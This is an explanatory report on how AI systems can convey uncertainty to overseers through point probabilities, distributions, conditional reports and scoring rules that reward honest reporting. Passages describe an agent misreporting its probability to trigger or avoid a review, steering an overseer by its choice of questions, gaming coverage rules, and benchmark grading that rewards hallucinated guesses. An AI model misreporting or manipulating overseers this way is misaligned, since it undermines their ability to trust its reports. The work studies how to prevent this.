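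On artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's samples. The probe also recovered the typical size of the next number, although the model writes one digit at a time and sometimes determines the size only late in the number. A similar probe for the mean predicted the true next value about as well as the average of 20 to 25 samples did.

The intervals were less reliable on unfamiliar data. Intervals from a probe trained on real series covered 88.5% of the samples for new series from the same collections, but 82.1% for series from collections it had not seen. Intervals from a probe trained only on artificial series covered 67.7% for real series. An overseer would also need access to the model's internals and a new probe for each model.

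These percentages measure how well the probe predicts the model's output, not whether that output is accurate. If Llama-2-7B were consistently wrong about a series, a perfect probe would reproduce its wrong distribution.

### Answers are not beliefs

A distribution over a model's answers can differ from its belief about the world even if the model is ideal. An agent that thinks a break has an 8% chance of happening, and must answer "yes" or "no", should say "no" every time, so an overseer who asked a hundred times might conclude that the agent was certain. Answers can also vary when there is nothing to be unsure about. A model repeatedly asked to name a US state may give many different names, all correct. *Hearsay or Fact?* distinguishes between how often an answer occurs and how likely an event is.

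Models often can't produce varied answers even on request. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, but when they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

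Training models to follow instructions seems to be part of the cause. In the OLMo 2 family, the average distance between the requested distribution and the sampled one, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 before this training and rose at each stage to 0.44. Changing how the software picks words from the model's probabilities can't fully fix this, because the probabilities themselves can be wrong. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads to a small Qwen model, which gave "heads" a probability of 68%. Training the model to reduce the mismatch lowered this to 4%. But the prompts in that training specified the distribution, so the training may not make a model's answers reflect its own uncertainty.

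A stated distribution can contain information that repeated answers lack. Jang and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how Americans would answer 100 survey questions. When GPT-4o answered as 100 different people, the average distance from the real results was 0.46. Asking it once for the whole distribution came closer, at 0.22. This complicates the SelfReflect results, because a summary scores worse on that measure if it shows more uncertainty than the model's answers do, even when the extra uncertainty is justified.

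Token probabilities have a similar problem. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model that splits probability between "urgent review" and "immediate escalation". Both phrases mean that the patient needs urgent attention, but rewording the prompt might change their probabilities from 45% and 15% to 20% and 40%. The total is 60% either way, but this is the probability that the model will use one of the two phrases. The probability that the patient's condition is urgent might be 51%.

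In tests with two small OpenAI models, Dixon found almost no correlation between how uncertain the wording was and how much uncertainty the evidence warranted. He then grouped phrases by meaning and fitted a conversion from those groups to probabilities, using 240 cases with known correct probabilities. On new cases, error margins meant to include the correct probabilities 90% of the time did so 94% and 90% of the time. An overseer could use the same method for a routine task, but would need cases with known probabilities, which are rare outside simulations.

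### Several quantities at once

Separate distributions for several quantities leave out how the quantities move together, just as separate point probabilities do. Suppose two services are each equally likely to be down for 2 minutes or 10 minutes, and a contract allows 12 minutes of total downtime. The chance of exceeding the limit is 50% if the same unknown fact makes both outages long or both short, 25% if the outages are independent, and zero if one is long exactly when the other is short. The two separate distributions are the same in all three cases.

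A joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of outcomes, would show the difference. It can also reveal second-order uncertainty. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) compares a fair coin with one that always lands the same way, though nobody knows which way. The chance of heads on a single toss is 50% for both coins, but the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) concludes more generally that joint predictions show whether more evidence could resolve an uncertainty.

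The overseer in the release example could use this by asking for the chance that the change would break both of two servers that run the same library version. The agent that doesn't know the version should answer 0.2 × 0.4² = 3.2%. An agent whose 8% is pure chance, independent on each server, should answer 0.08² = 0.64%. The overseer could infer from the higher figure that the servers share an unknown, but not what it is.

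A joint distribution over the break and the results of all six tests would identify the library test, because only that test's result would change the chance of a break. But if each test has two possible results, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and the agent would have to state 127 probabilities. The overseer needs only the name of the library test and three figures that can be calculated from those probabilities: the 20% chance of the new version and the chance of a break under each version, 40% and 0%.

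## What can a conditional report tell an overseer that the other formats cannot?

The overseer in the release example can use a conditional report to choose which test to run, and the report needs only a few numbers for this. A complete conditional report has four parts.

| Part | Release example |
|---|---|
| An open question | Which library version does the server run? |
| The probability of each answer | New 20%, old 80% |
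| The probability of the conclusion under each answer | The chance of a break is 40% with the new version and 0% with the old one |
| What would settle the question | The library compatibility test, which costs 2 |

With this report, the overseer can go straight to the right test, which lowers the expected loss from 8 to 4. A fully informed overseer could do no better, so the format omits nothing that would improve this decision.

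The overall chance of a break is still 8%, so the improvement doesn't come from a more accurate probability. Splitting a question into parts doesn't reliably improve a model's estimate. When Potash compared models' direct answers with the figures implied by their own conditional probabilities, the implied figure was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

### What is an answer worth?

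The value of settling a question is a difference in expected loss, like the value of a report:

value = lowest expected loss now − Σ P(z) × (lowest expected loss given answer z)

The sum runs over the possible answers z. For the library version, it gives 8 − 2 = 6, as before. The same formula works for unreliable tests if z stands for the test result. A library test that gave the wrong result one time in ten would be worth 4.6.

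The value is zero whenever the same action is best under every answer. If a review cost 50, the overseer would release the change even after learning that the server runs the new version, because the expected loss from releasing would be only 40. The test result would be worth nothing, even though it could move the chance of a break from 8% to 40%. The value is also zero if the overseer already knows the answer or if the answer has no bearing on the conclusion.

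An agent that knew the overseer's losses could do this calculation itself and recommend a test. But overseers with different losses can all use the same conditional report. For an overseer whose reviews cost 3, for example, the answer is worth 2.4, barely more than the test costs.

### Do models know what their conclusions depend on?

A conditional report helps only if the AI names the right question. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can do this for forecasts. They define a crux as a question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They compared three ways of finding cruxes:

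- asking a model in advance which questions the forecasts will disagree on
- extracting the key assumptions from one finished forecast
- comparing every pair of forecasts and listing the factual questions on which the two differ

The forecasts covered 59 games in a US college basketball tournament and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. Each game had nine forecasts, and each event had 29 or 30.

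To compare two lists, the researchers took up to 25 questions from each and grouped those about the same fact. The overlap is the share of groups that contain questions from both lists. This share is hard to interpret alone because many questions match no others, and a group of one question can't contain questions from both lists. The researchers therefore kept the groups fixed and randomly reassigned the questions to the two lists many times. The average overlap across these shuffles is the permutation baseline.

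Suppose each list has two questions, and the four questions form two groups of two. The overlap is 100% if each group contains one question from each list, and zero if each group contains both questions from one list. Four of the six ways to assign the questions give 100% and two give zero, so the baseline is 67%.

| Source of the cruxes | Forecasts | Overlap with cruxes from comparing forecasts | Baseline |
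|---|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | Basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Named in advance | Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| One forecast | Basketball | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| One forecast | Metaculus | 48.5% | 44.0% |

Cruxes named in advance matched worse than chance in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. Chance here means the overlap expected between two lists drawn at random from the same pool, not the score of questions on an unrelated subject, which would have matched nothing and scored zero. A score far below chance means that the model expected different kinds of disagreement from the ones that occurred. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, one crux the model named was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts disagreed on matters such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

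Vague wording explains only part of the mismatch. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific cruxes, the gap for basketball shrank from 25 points to 16, but only because the baseline fell while the overlap stayed at about 17%.

A single forecast was a better source but omitted many cruxes. In basketball, one forecast yielded about 12 questions, which covered 29% of the sampled cruxes from the other forecasts. A random selection of the same size would have covered 38%. On Metaculus, the cruxes from one forecast were indistinguishable from a random sample. In basketball, more forecasts continued to add new cruxes. Five forecasts contained 61% of the distinct cruxes in all nine, and seven contained 83%.

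Comparing forecasts was cheap in these tests. For each basketball game, asking in advance cost about 1 cent, and comparing all 36 pairs of forecasts cost 6 to 8 cents. Extracting cruxes cost about a tenth of a cent per forecast. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of forecasts, so the 30 forecasts for each Metaculus event made 435 pairs, which cost about $4 to compare. These figures exclude the cost of producing the forecasts. If each forecast took a coding agent an hour, producing nine or thirty of them would be the main expense.

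The tests may understate what a good agent can do. Most of the models were small. On Metaculus, the model that named cruxes in advance was given only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. The basketball forecasts were also based on different scouting reports, so some may have disagreed only because one report included a statistic that another left out. An agent that has just written a change to a web service has more information about it than a model that hasn't started, so it is more like a model that has finished a single forecast.

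### Does disagreement pick out what matters?

Repeated forecasts can differ on trivial points, and they can all rest on the same false assumption. If the agent in the release example assumed in every run that the server had the old library version, comparing the runs would not reveal the crux. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, so their results don't show whether the missed cruxes would have changed many forecasts.

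Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measured how much cruxes matter in the world. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market in which people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Eight models read up to ten news articles about each question and proposed one smaller question that should be settled within a 30-day window. Another model determined when events settled it. The researchers then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment, p, with the average in the 24 hours after, p′:

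score = p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

If the probabilities are calibrated and only the crux changes them, the average score equals the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits. In the release example, learning that the library version is new raises the chance of a break from 8% to 40%, which scores 0.56. Learning that it is old lowers the chance to 0%, which scores 0.12. The weighted average, 0.2 × 0.56 + 0.8 × 0.12, is 0.21 bits, which is the amount of uncertainty that comes from the library version.

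The models' cruxes were far less informative than that. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a random moment in the same window and 0.129 for the moment when the price moved most. The last figure isn't a realistic target, because the largest movement may come from noise or an event nobody could have foreseen. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat the random moment by a statistically significant margin, but the other five models did not. More capable models tended to score higher, so newer ones may do better.

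Even these small scores reflected some useful information. Dai and colleagues asked three other models to forecast the original questions with and without the answer to a crux. The answers to Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes lowered the average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less, although their market score was nearly as high.

A low score doesn't always mean that a fact is unimportant. In one market, traders bet on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and this question scored 0.135 when they arrested two people. DeepSeek V3.1's question also required a suspect to be charged. The charges came four days later, after the price had already moved, and that question scored only 0.002. Prices can also move because of unrelated news on the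 same day.

The two studies leave the objection partly open. CruxBench shows that questions named in advance can be informative even if the model's own forecasts would not have disagreed about them. But Reber and colleagues did not test whether the cruxes they found by comparing forecasts are more valuable. Market movements also don't measure value to an overseer. If a review cost 50, the library version would still account for 0.21 bits, but learning it would not change the decision. An overseer can use disagreement between runs to find the assumptions behind an AI's answer, then use the value formula to decide which ones to check.

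### Reports assembled by software

A model doesn't have to describe its own reasoning if the system keeps the parts separate from the start. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, have a model interpret the evidence and use ordinary software to combine it. The starting probability comes from historical data or from the model's background knowledge. The model then reads each piece of evidence in a separate call and rates how strongly it supports each possible answer. The software converts these ratings into numbers and applies Bayes' rule:

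P(answer | all evidence) ∝ P(answer) × P(item 1 | answer) × P(item 2 | answer) × …

Suppose the starting chance of a break is 8%, or odds of 8 to 92, and an error log is four times as likely to appear if the change is faulty. The log raises the odds to 32 to 92, which is a 26% chance. The overseer can see how much the log mattered by removing it, which returns the chance to 8%. The formula assumes that the items of evidence are independent given the answer. If a second document quoted the log, counting both would raise the chance to 58%, so LEAP groups items from the same source and keeps only one from each group.

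On a subset of tasks, LEAP had a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy (0.088 versus 0.184) and a lower Brier score (0.206 versus 0.269) than the ordinary method, in which a model reads all the same evidence at once. LEAP used about twice as many tokens, mainly because it rated items more than once. A version that rated each item once used about as many tokens as the ordinary method and still had a Brier score of 0.222. Without the starting probability, LEAP did worse than the ordinary method.

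A conditional report shows how new evidence could change the probability, whereas LEAP shows what the existing evidence contributed to it. Removing the error log from LEAP's calculation gives the probability for someone who never saw the log, which may differ from the probability for someone who learns it was forged. LEAP also can't recover information that the system never retrieved, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. An overseer would use LEAP to decide which evidence to double-check, but would need something else to find the missing library test.

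### The Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI is a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for a system that answers questions with probabilities and has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the original version, in which a world model generates causal hypotheses that could explain the available observations, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer given stated conditions. An overseer who already knew the open question could build a conditional report by asking for each conditional probability in turn.

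*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that could find the question on its own. A neural network called the Predictor can answer a query directly or use an Explainer, which proposes relevant statements such as "the server runs the new version". The Predictor then estimates how likely these statements are and how likely the answer is given each of them, and averages the results. The system can return the statements along with the final number.

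That would give an overseer much of what a conditional report contains, but the basic output is still a point probability. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, which is developing the system, gives the example of asking whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. The Explainer also looks for statements that help the Predictor, which may not be the ones an overseer can easily check.

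Training would separate "someone claimed that X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor estimates whether a claim is true instead of imitating people who make it. Bengio and colleagues state what a method for sorting text this way must achieve, but don't supply a finished one. Their formal accuracy results apply only in the limit of ever more data and computation. They also accept that the network might hold beliefs it can't express as statements, and the Explainer would not reveal those beliefs.

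### Questions nobody named

A conditional report's most serious weakness is that it can leave out a crux. If the agent has never considered that the server's disk might be full, neither branch of its report includes that risk, and the agent is wrong to say that the change cannot break the service under the old library version.

The agent can allow for this by leaving some probability for causes it hasn't identified. Suppose it gives a 5% chance of a break under the old version instead of 0%. The overall chance rises to 12%, so without a test the overseer would order a review. The library test is then worth 4 instead of 6, which is still enough to justify running it. But the report gives the overseer no way to investigate that 5%.

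Naming an irrelevant question can be worse than naming none. If the agent wrongly identifies the time zone as the crux, the overseer runs a time-zone test at a loss of 2, learns nothing useful, and releases the change at an expected loss of 8. The total is 10, compared with 8 for an overseer who saw only the point probability. An AI could also steer the overseer toward a particular decision by choosing which questions to name.

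### Too many branches

A report with one yes-or-no question has two branches, but a report with ten has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers, each with its own chance of a break. Most of these combinations never occur, so nobody can check their probabilities against outcomes, which also makes the report harder to score.

Treating each question separately reduces the report to at most 30 numbers: for each question, the chance of a "yes" and the chance of a break under each answer. This works when one or two questions matter much more than the rest, as in the release example, but it can miss questions that matter only in combination. Suppose a change breaks the service whenever two settings differ, and each setting is equally likely to be on or off. Learning either one leaves the chance of a break at 50%, so each question seems useless and the overseer orders a review, for a loss of 10. Learning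 both would show whether the change is safe and lower the expected loss to 5, or 9 after adding two tests at 2 each.

A Bayesian network can reduce the number of branches without treating every question separately, because it records which facts directly affect which others. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a simplified version, called a conditional tree, by asking experts to make trees about AI risk. An overseer can also ask about one question at a time, settle it, and request a new report. This keeps each report short, but the agent still has to recognise pairs of questions like the two settings.

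### Finding a fact or changing it

The word "if" in a conditional report can refer to an observation or to an action. One of Potash's test items describes 500 batteries charged slowly or quickly. Of the slowly charged ones, 59.8% kept more than 80% of their capacity. But technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from a newer production line, and those batteries lasted longer anyway. If someone charged a randomly chosen battery slowly, its chance of keeping that much capacity would be only 52.6%. To calculate this, the model has to weight each production line's success rate under slow charging by that line's share of all the batteries.

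The seven models nearly always got such questions right. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each made one mistake, on the same item, giving the observed rate when the question was about an action. DeepSeek answered 67% instead of 60.5%, although it had correctly given every figure needed for the calculation in separate answers. The test was small, with five items per model in the main comparison, and every item supplied a complete table of counts. An agent working on a real server would have to work out for itself which other factors mattered.

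An overseer could make the same mistake in the release example. The report gives a 40% chance of a break with the new library version and no chance with the old one, so the overseer might install the old version to make the change safe. That would work if the new library causes the break. But the cause could instead be a stricter memory limit on all servers that have the new version. In that case, checking the library version would still predict whether the change is safe, but replacing the library would not prevent the break. The agent should therefore state whether its probabilities apply when the overseer finds a certain version or when the overseer installs it.

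The distinction can also affect how an AI predicts the consequences of its own reports. An agent that usually gives low risk figures to well-tested changes might treat its own report of "2%" as evidence that a change was well tested. In Scientist AI, the Predictor is supposed to avoid this by treating a released answer as set from outside, and therefore as no evidence about the change. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), the two ways of treating a report give different results only if the predictor models the process that generates its own reports.

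## Which formats allow honest reports to be rewarded?

If developers grade an AI system's reports and train it on the grades, the system will tend to give the reports that earn the best grades. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. A rule that gave every report the same penalty would be proper, but it would give the AI no reason to be honest. Whether a strictly proper rule exists depends on the format, even for an AI that cares only about its score and not about what the overseer decides.

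### Point probabilities

Suppose the agent in the release example believes that the chance of a break is p and reports q. The Brier score gives it a penalty of (1 − q)² if the change breaks the service and q² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If an agent believes an event has probability p and reports q, its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. An agent that believes 8% expects a penalty of 0.0736 if it reports 8%, 0.080 if it reports 0% and 0.088 if it reports 20%.

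An equally sensible-looking rule can fail to reward honesty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, not its square, the same agent would expect a penalty of 0.147 for reporting "8%" and 0.080 for reporting "0%". It would minimize its expected penalty by reporting every risk below 50% as zero.

The Brier score also relates to the overseer's losses. An overseer whose reviews cost 10 loses 90 more than necessary by releasing a change that breaks the service, and 10 more than necessary by reviewing a harmless one. Grading the agent on this avoidable loss would be proper but not strictly proper, because every report below 10% leads to the same decision. Averaging the avoidable loss over all review costs from 0 to 100 gives exactly 50 times the Brier score. The Brier score therefore suits an agent whose reports go to many overseers with different cut-offs.

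Its weakness is that it barely penalizes small errors. Reporting 11% instead of 8% adds only 0.0009 to the expected penalty but makes the overseer order a review that isn't worthwhile.

For a question with several possible answers, the Brier score sums the squared gaps across all of them. This version is also strictly proper, so developers can reward honest reports of outcome distributions as well as single probabilities.

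### Intervals and sets

An agent can easily game a rule based only on coverage. To reach 90%, it can answer "between zero and infinity" nine times in ten and "exactly one second" the tenth time. Its coverage will be almost exactly right, but the overseer will learn nothing from these answers.

The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery described in 2007, also charges for width. For an interval from l to u with an allowed miss rate of α, the penalty is

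(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance between the outcome and the interval, if it falls outside)

For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20. An agent that predicts 2 to 9 minutes of downtime gets a penalty of 7 if the outage lasts 5 minutes and 7 + 20 = 27 if it lasts 10.

Raising the upper end by a tenth of a minute adds 0.1 to the penalty, but reduces it by 2 whenever the outage lasts longer than the new upper end. The agent should therefore keep raising it until the chance of a longer outage falls to 0.1/2, or 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best report runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The overseer has to ask for those percentiles, because an agent asked only for "a 90% interval" could honestly give the range from the minimum to the 90th percentile, which would score worse.

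A scoring rule for prediction sets can give a fixed penalty for each answer listed and a penalty of 1 if the true answer is missing. If the fixed penalty is 0.3, the agent should list every answer with a probability above 30%. With 50% on the database, 35% on the library, 10% on the network and 5% on the disk, it should list the first two. This rule rewards honest reporting, but it produces a list of every answer above 30% rather than a set with a chosen coverage.

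### Why variance needs a second number

An overseer might want one number for how spread out a quantity is, such as its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). In *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, Frongillo and Kash (2018) call a property elicitable if some scoring rule makes its true value the unique best report. The mean and median are elicitable, using squared error and absolute error respectively, but the variance is not.

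To see why, suppose an agent is certain that an outage will last 2 minutes. The variance is 0, so "0" must have the lowest penalty when the outage lasts 2 minutes. By the same argument, this must also be true when it lasts 10 minutes. An agent that considers 2 and 10 minutes equally likely expects the average of a report's penalties in the two cases, so "0" is still its best report even though the true variance is 16.

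The overseer can find the variance by asking for two numbers. The agent reports the mean duration, 6, and the mean of the squared duration, 52, and the overseer calculates 52 − 6² = 16. Both numbers are averages, so squared error rewards honest reports of both. The elicitation complexity of a property is the smallest number of quantities an agent must report for the overseer to calculate it. For the variance, it is two. Frongillo and Kash restrict which quantities count, because an agent could otherwise encode a whole distribution in the digits of a single number.

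The average loss in the worst 20% of cases matters to an overseer worried about severe outages. Here too, no rule can reward an honest report of that average alone, but a rule can reward an honest report of the average together with the loss at which the worst 20% begins.

Observing more outcomes can also help. If the same kind of outage happens twice, independently, half the squared difference between the two durations averages 16, which is the variance. The overseer can then score a reported variance directly against the value computed from the two outages.

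### Second-order distributions

A second-order distribution is harder to reward, because a single outcome contains too little information. In the release example, one agent puts 80% on a breakage probability of 0% and 20% on a breakage probability of 40%. Another is sure that the probability is exactly 8%. Take any report and any scoring rule, and let a be the penalty if the change breaks the service and b the penalty if it doesn't. The first agent expects

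0.8 × b + 0.2 × (0.4a + 0.6b) = 0.08a + 0.92b

and the second agent also expects 0.08a + 0.92b. Every report has the same expected penalty for both agents, so whichever report is best for one is best for the other. No rule can make each of them strictly prefer its own.

A rule can at best make the agents indifferent. For example, if it applies the Brier score to the average of the second-order distribution, both agents can report honestly without lowering their expected score, but doing so doesn't raise it either.

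Developers have nevertheless trained models to produce second-order distributions. A typical loss function has one part that rewards accurate predictions, which pushes the model towards appearing certain, and another that penalises narrow distributions. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that the loss functions then in use did not reward faithful reports. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended this result to two broad kinds of loss function, one favouring reports that are too narrow and the other favouring reports that are too wide. The width of such a model's distribution therefore depends partly on how heavily its developers weighted the two parts.

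Asking about two outcomes with a shared cause can distinguish the agents. One gives a 3.2% chance that two servers with the same library version will both break, and the other gives 0.64%. These are ordinary probabilities of an observable event, so the Brier score rewards each agent for reporting the probability it believes.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a training method. A model learns to predict one outcome, and then a second outcome from the same source after seeing the first. If it already knows everything relevant about the source, the first outcome doesn't help. When one server breaks, the agent that was unsure of the library version should raise its estimate for the other from 8% to 40%, because the break shows that both run the new version. The agent whose 8% is pure chance should stay at 8%. The size of the change gives the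 variance of the right probability:

0.08 × (0.40 − 0.08) = 0.0256

This variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model with calibrated predictions for pairs also gives calibrated estimates of the variance. On images that several people had labelled, their estimates were better than those of existing methods.

Two outcomes per case reveal only the mean and variance of the second-order distribution. According to *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024), an overseer with k outcomes per case can check a finer approximation, which approaches the full distribution as k grows. Many decisions produce only one outcome, though, and even with two, the reward for honesty can be small. If the first agent reported 0.64% instead of 3.2%, its expected Brier penalty would rise by only 0.0007. It would take about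 750 pairs of outcomes for the honest report's average advantage to exceed two standard errors.

### Probability ranges

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) consider scoring rules under which an honest range scores at least as well as any other report, whichever probability in the range is right. They prove that the only such rules give every report the same score. Seidenfeld and others had reached similar negative results from 2012 onwards.

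Suppose, for example, that an overseer scores point probabilities with the Brier score and wants to add a penalty for the range "0% to 40%".

1. If the right probability is 0%, the report "0%" has an expected penalty of 0. The range must do at least as well, so its expected penalty there can be at most 0.
2. If the right probability is 40%, the report "40%" has an expected penalty of 0.24, so the range's can be at most 0.24.
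3. The expected penalty of any fixed report changes in a straight line as the probability changes. At 8%, a fifth of the way from 0% to 40%, the range's penalty is therefore at most 0.048.
4. An agent that is sure of 8% expects 0.0736 for saying so. It would do better to report the range.

A penalty low enough for agents that really hold the range is thus low enough to attract agents that don't.

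Singh and colleagues propose a fix in which the overseer randomly chooses a rule for turning the range into a decision, such as acting on the upper end or the midpoint. If the agent knows that only the upper end counts, it has no reason to report the lower end honestly. The overseer therefore announces only a distribution over the possible rules before the agent reports the range, and draws one afterward.

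For example, the overseer might act on the number a fraction λ of the way from the lower end of the reported range to the upper end. The range "0% to 40%" becomes 10% if λ is 0.25 and 30% if λ is 0.75. The agent receives a share of the overseer's payoff from the resulting decision. Because the overseer might act on any point in the range, the agent has to report both ends honestly.

This works only if each probability has its own best action. An overseer who can only release or review would treat "2% to 6%" and "0% to 9%" alike, since every number in both ranges leads to a release. Scoring the drawn number with the Brier score would avoid that problem. The proof also assumes that the agent, which has no single probability of its own, uses the overseer's λ to judge its prospects.

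Even then, the method wouldn't reveal the library version in the release example. That agent has a precise overall belief of 8%, so its best report is "8% to 8%".

### Words

Scoring "very unlikely" requires first deciding which probabilities it stands for. One approach is to assign each term the midpoint of its range and apply the Brier score. On the US intelligence scale in Directive 203, the midpoints are 3% for "almost no chance" and 12.5% for "very unlikely". But an agent that believes 7% would then get a better expected score by saying "almost no chance", because 7% is closer to 3% than to 12.5%, even though the directive calls 7% "very unlikely".

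A better approach is to score the boundaries. By choosing a term, the agent places the risk above or below each of the directive's six boundaries: 5%, 20%, 45%, 55%, 80% and 95%. For each boundary t, the penalty is 1 − t if the agent placed the risk below t and the service broke, and t if it placed the risk above t and the service didn't break. The agent then does best to place the risk on the side where it really believes it lies. An agent that believes 8% faces these penalties:

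| Term | If the service breaks | If it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 3.00 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Very unlikely | 2.05 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Unlikely | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

An agent minimizes its expected penalty by choosing the right term. But the rule scores only the band of probabilities the term stands for, so an agent that has noticed a warning sign earns nothing extra for writing "there is a chance" instead of "it is doubtful" when both phrases stand for the same band.

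### Conditional reports

An overseer can score a conditional report in two steps if someone checks the condition. After a test shows which version of the library it is, the overseer uses the Brier score to score the agent's 20% chance of the new version. Once the change is live, the overseer does the same for the chance of a break that the agent gave for that version.

This rewards honest numbers, but it doesn't necessarily reward choosing a useful question. Suppose for now that the overseer releases the change whatever the test shows. An honest report about the library version has an expected penalty of 0.16 for the version and 0.048 for the break, or 0.208 in total. If the agent instead names the server's time zone, which it already knows and which has no effect, its expected penalty is 0 for the time zone and 0.0736 for the break, so it scores better with a useless question. Giving the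 first step a tenth of the weight would solve the problem here, because the expected penalty for the library report would fall to 0.064, below the 0.0736 for the time zone report.

A more basic difficulty is that some branches never produce an outcome. If the test shows the new version, the overseer orders a review, which repairs any fault. Nobody learns whether the original change would have broken the service, so the agent's 40% is never scored, and it could have reported 90% without penalty.

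When some predictions go unscored, an agent can also have a reason to influence the decision. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied an expert who predicts the result of each available action and has no stake in which one the decision maker chooses. They proved that many standard scoring rules fail to reward honesty when the decision maker takes the most promising action.

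The release example shows how this happens, even without tests. Suppose the agent gets a Brier penalty only if the overseer releases the change. An agent that believes 8% expects a penalty of 0.0736 if it reports 8%, but none if it reports 11% and triggers a review. Suppose instead that the overseer gives 1 minus the Brier penalty for each released change and nothing for a reviewed one. An agent that believes 30% then gets nothing if it reports 30%, but expects about 0.75 if it reports 9%.

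Yiling Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, solve this by making the decision partly random. The overseer follows the report 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. After a release, the overseer divides the agent's score by the probability that release had, either 0.99 or 0.01. The expected score then equals the ordinary Brier score whichever decision is more likely, so the agent can't gain by changing the decision.

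The repair increases the average loss. Releasing a change with a 40% chance of a break has an expected loss 30 higher than reviewing it, so doing this one time in a hundred adds 0.3 to the average. This is small here, but an overseer could not accept such releases if a break might be catastrophic. Chen and colleagues prove that every available action needs some chance of being chosen. Lowering that chance makes the rare scores larger and therefore noisier.

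### Confidence targets in training

Many benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right beats "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers in this all-or-nothing way. They propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with confidence c in its answer expects

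c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a 50% target, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The last of these matches the overseer in the release example, for whom a wrong release is nine times as costly as an unnecessary review.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that the usual grading by accuracy can favour the worse model. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini scored higher when the questions stated how errors would count. They also tested a simple safeguard on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.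 This reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

### Calibration rewards and how models exploit them

A confidence target reveals only whether a model's confidence is above t. To train a model to state a number, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined correctness with the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

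reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best to state q = p, and to choose the answer with the highest p.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions from which they had sometimes removed the relevant passages. Compared with training on correctness alone, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 instead of 0.37, while accuracy was almost the same (62% versus 63%). On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46, which is a large improvement, but an overseer with a 10% cut-off could not rely on numbers that are off by 21 points on average. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

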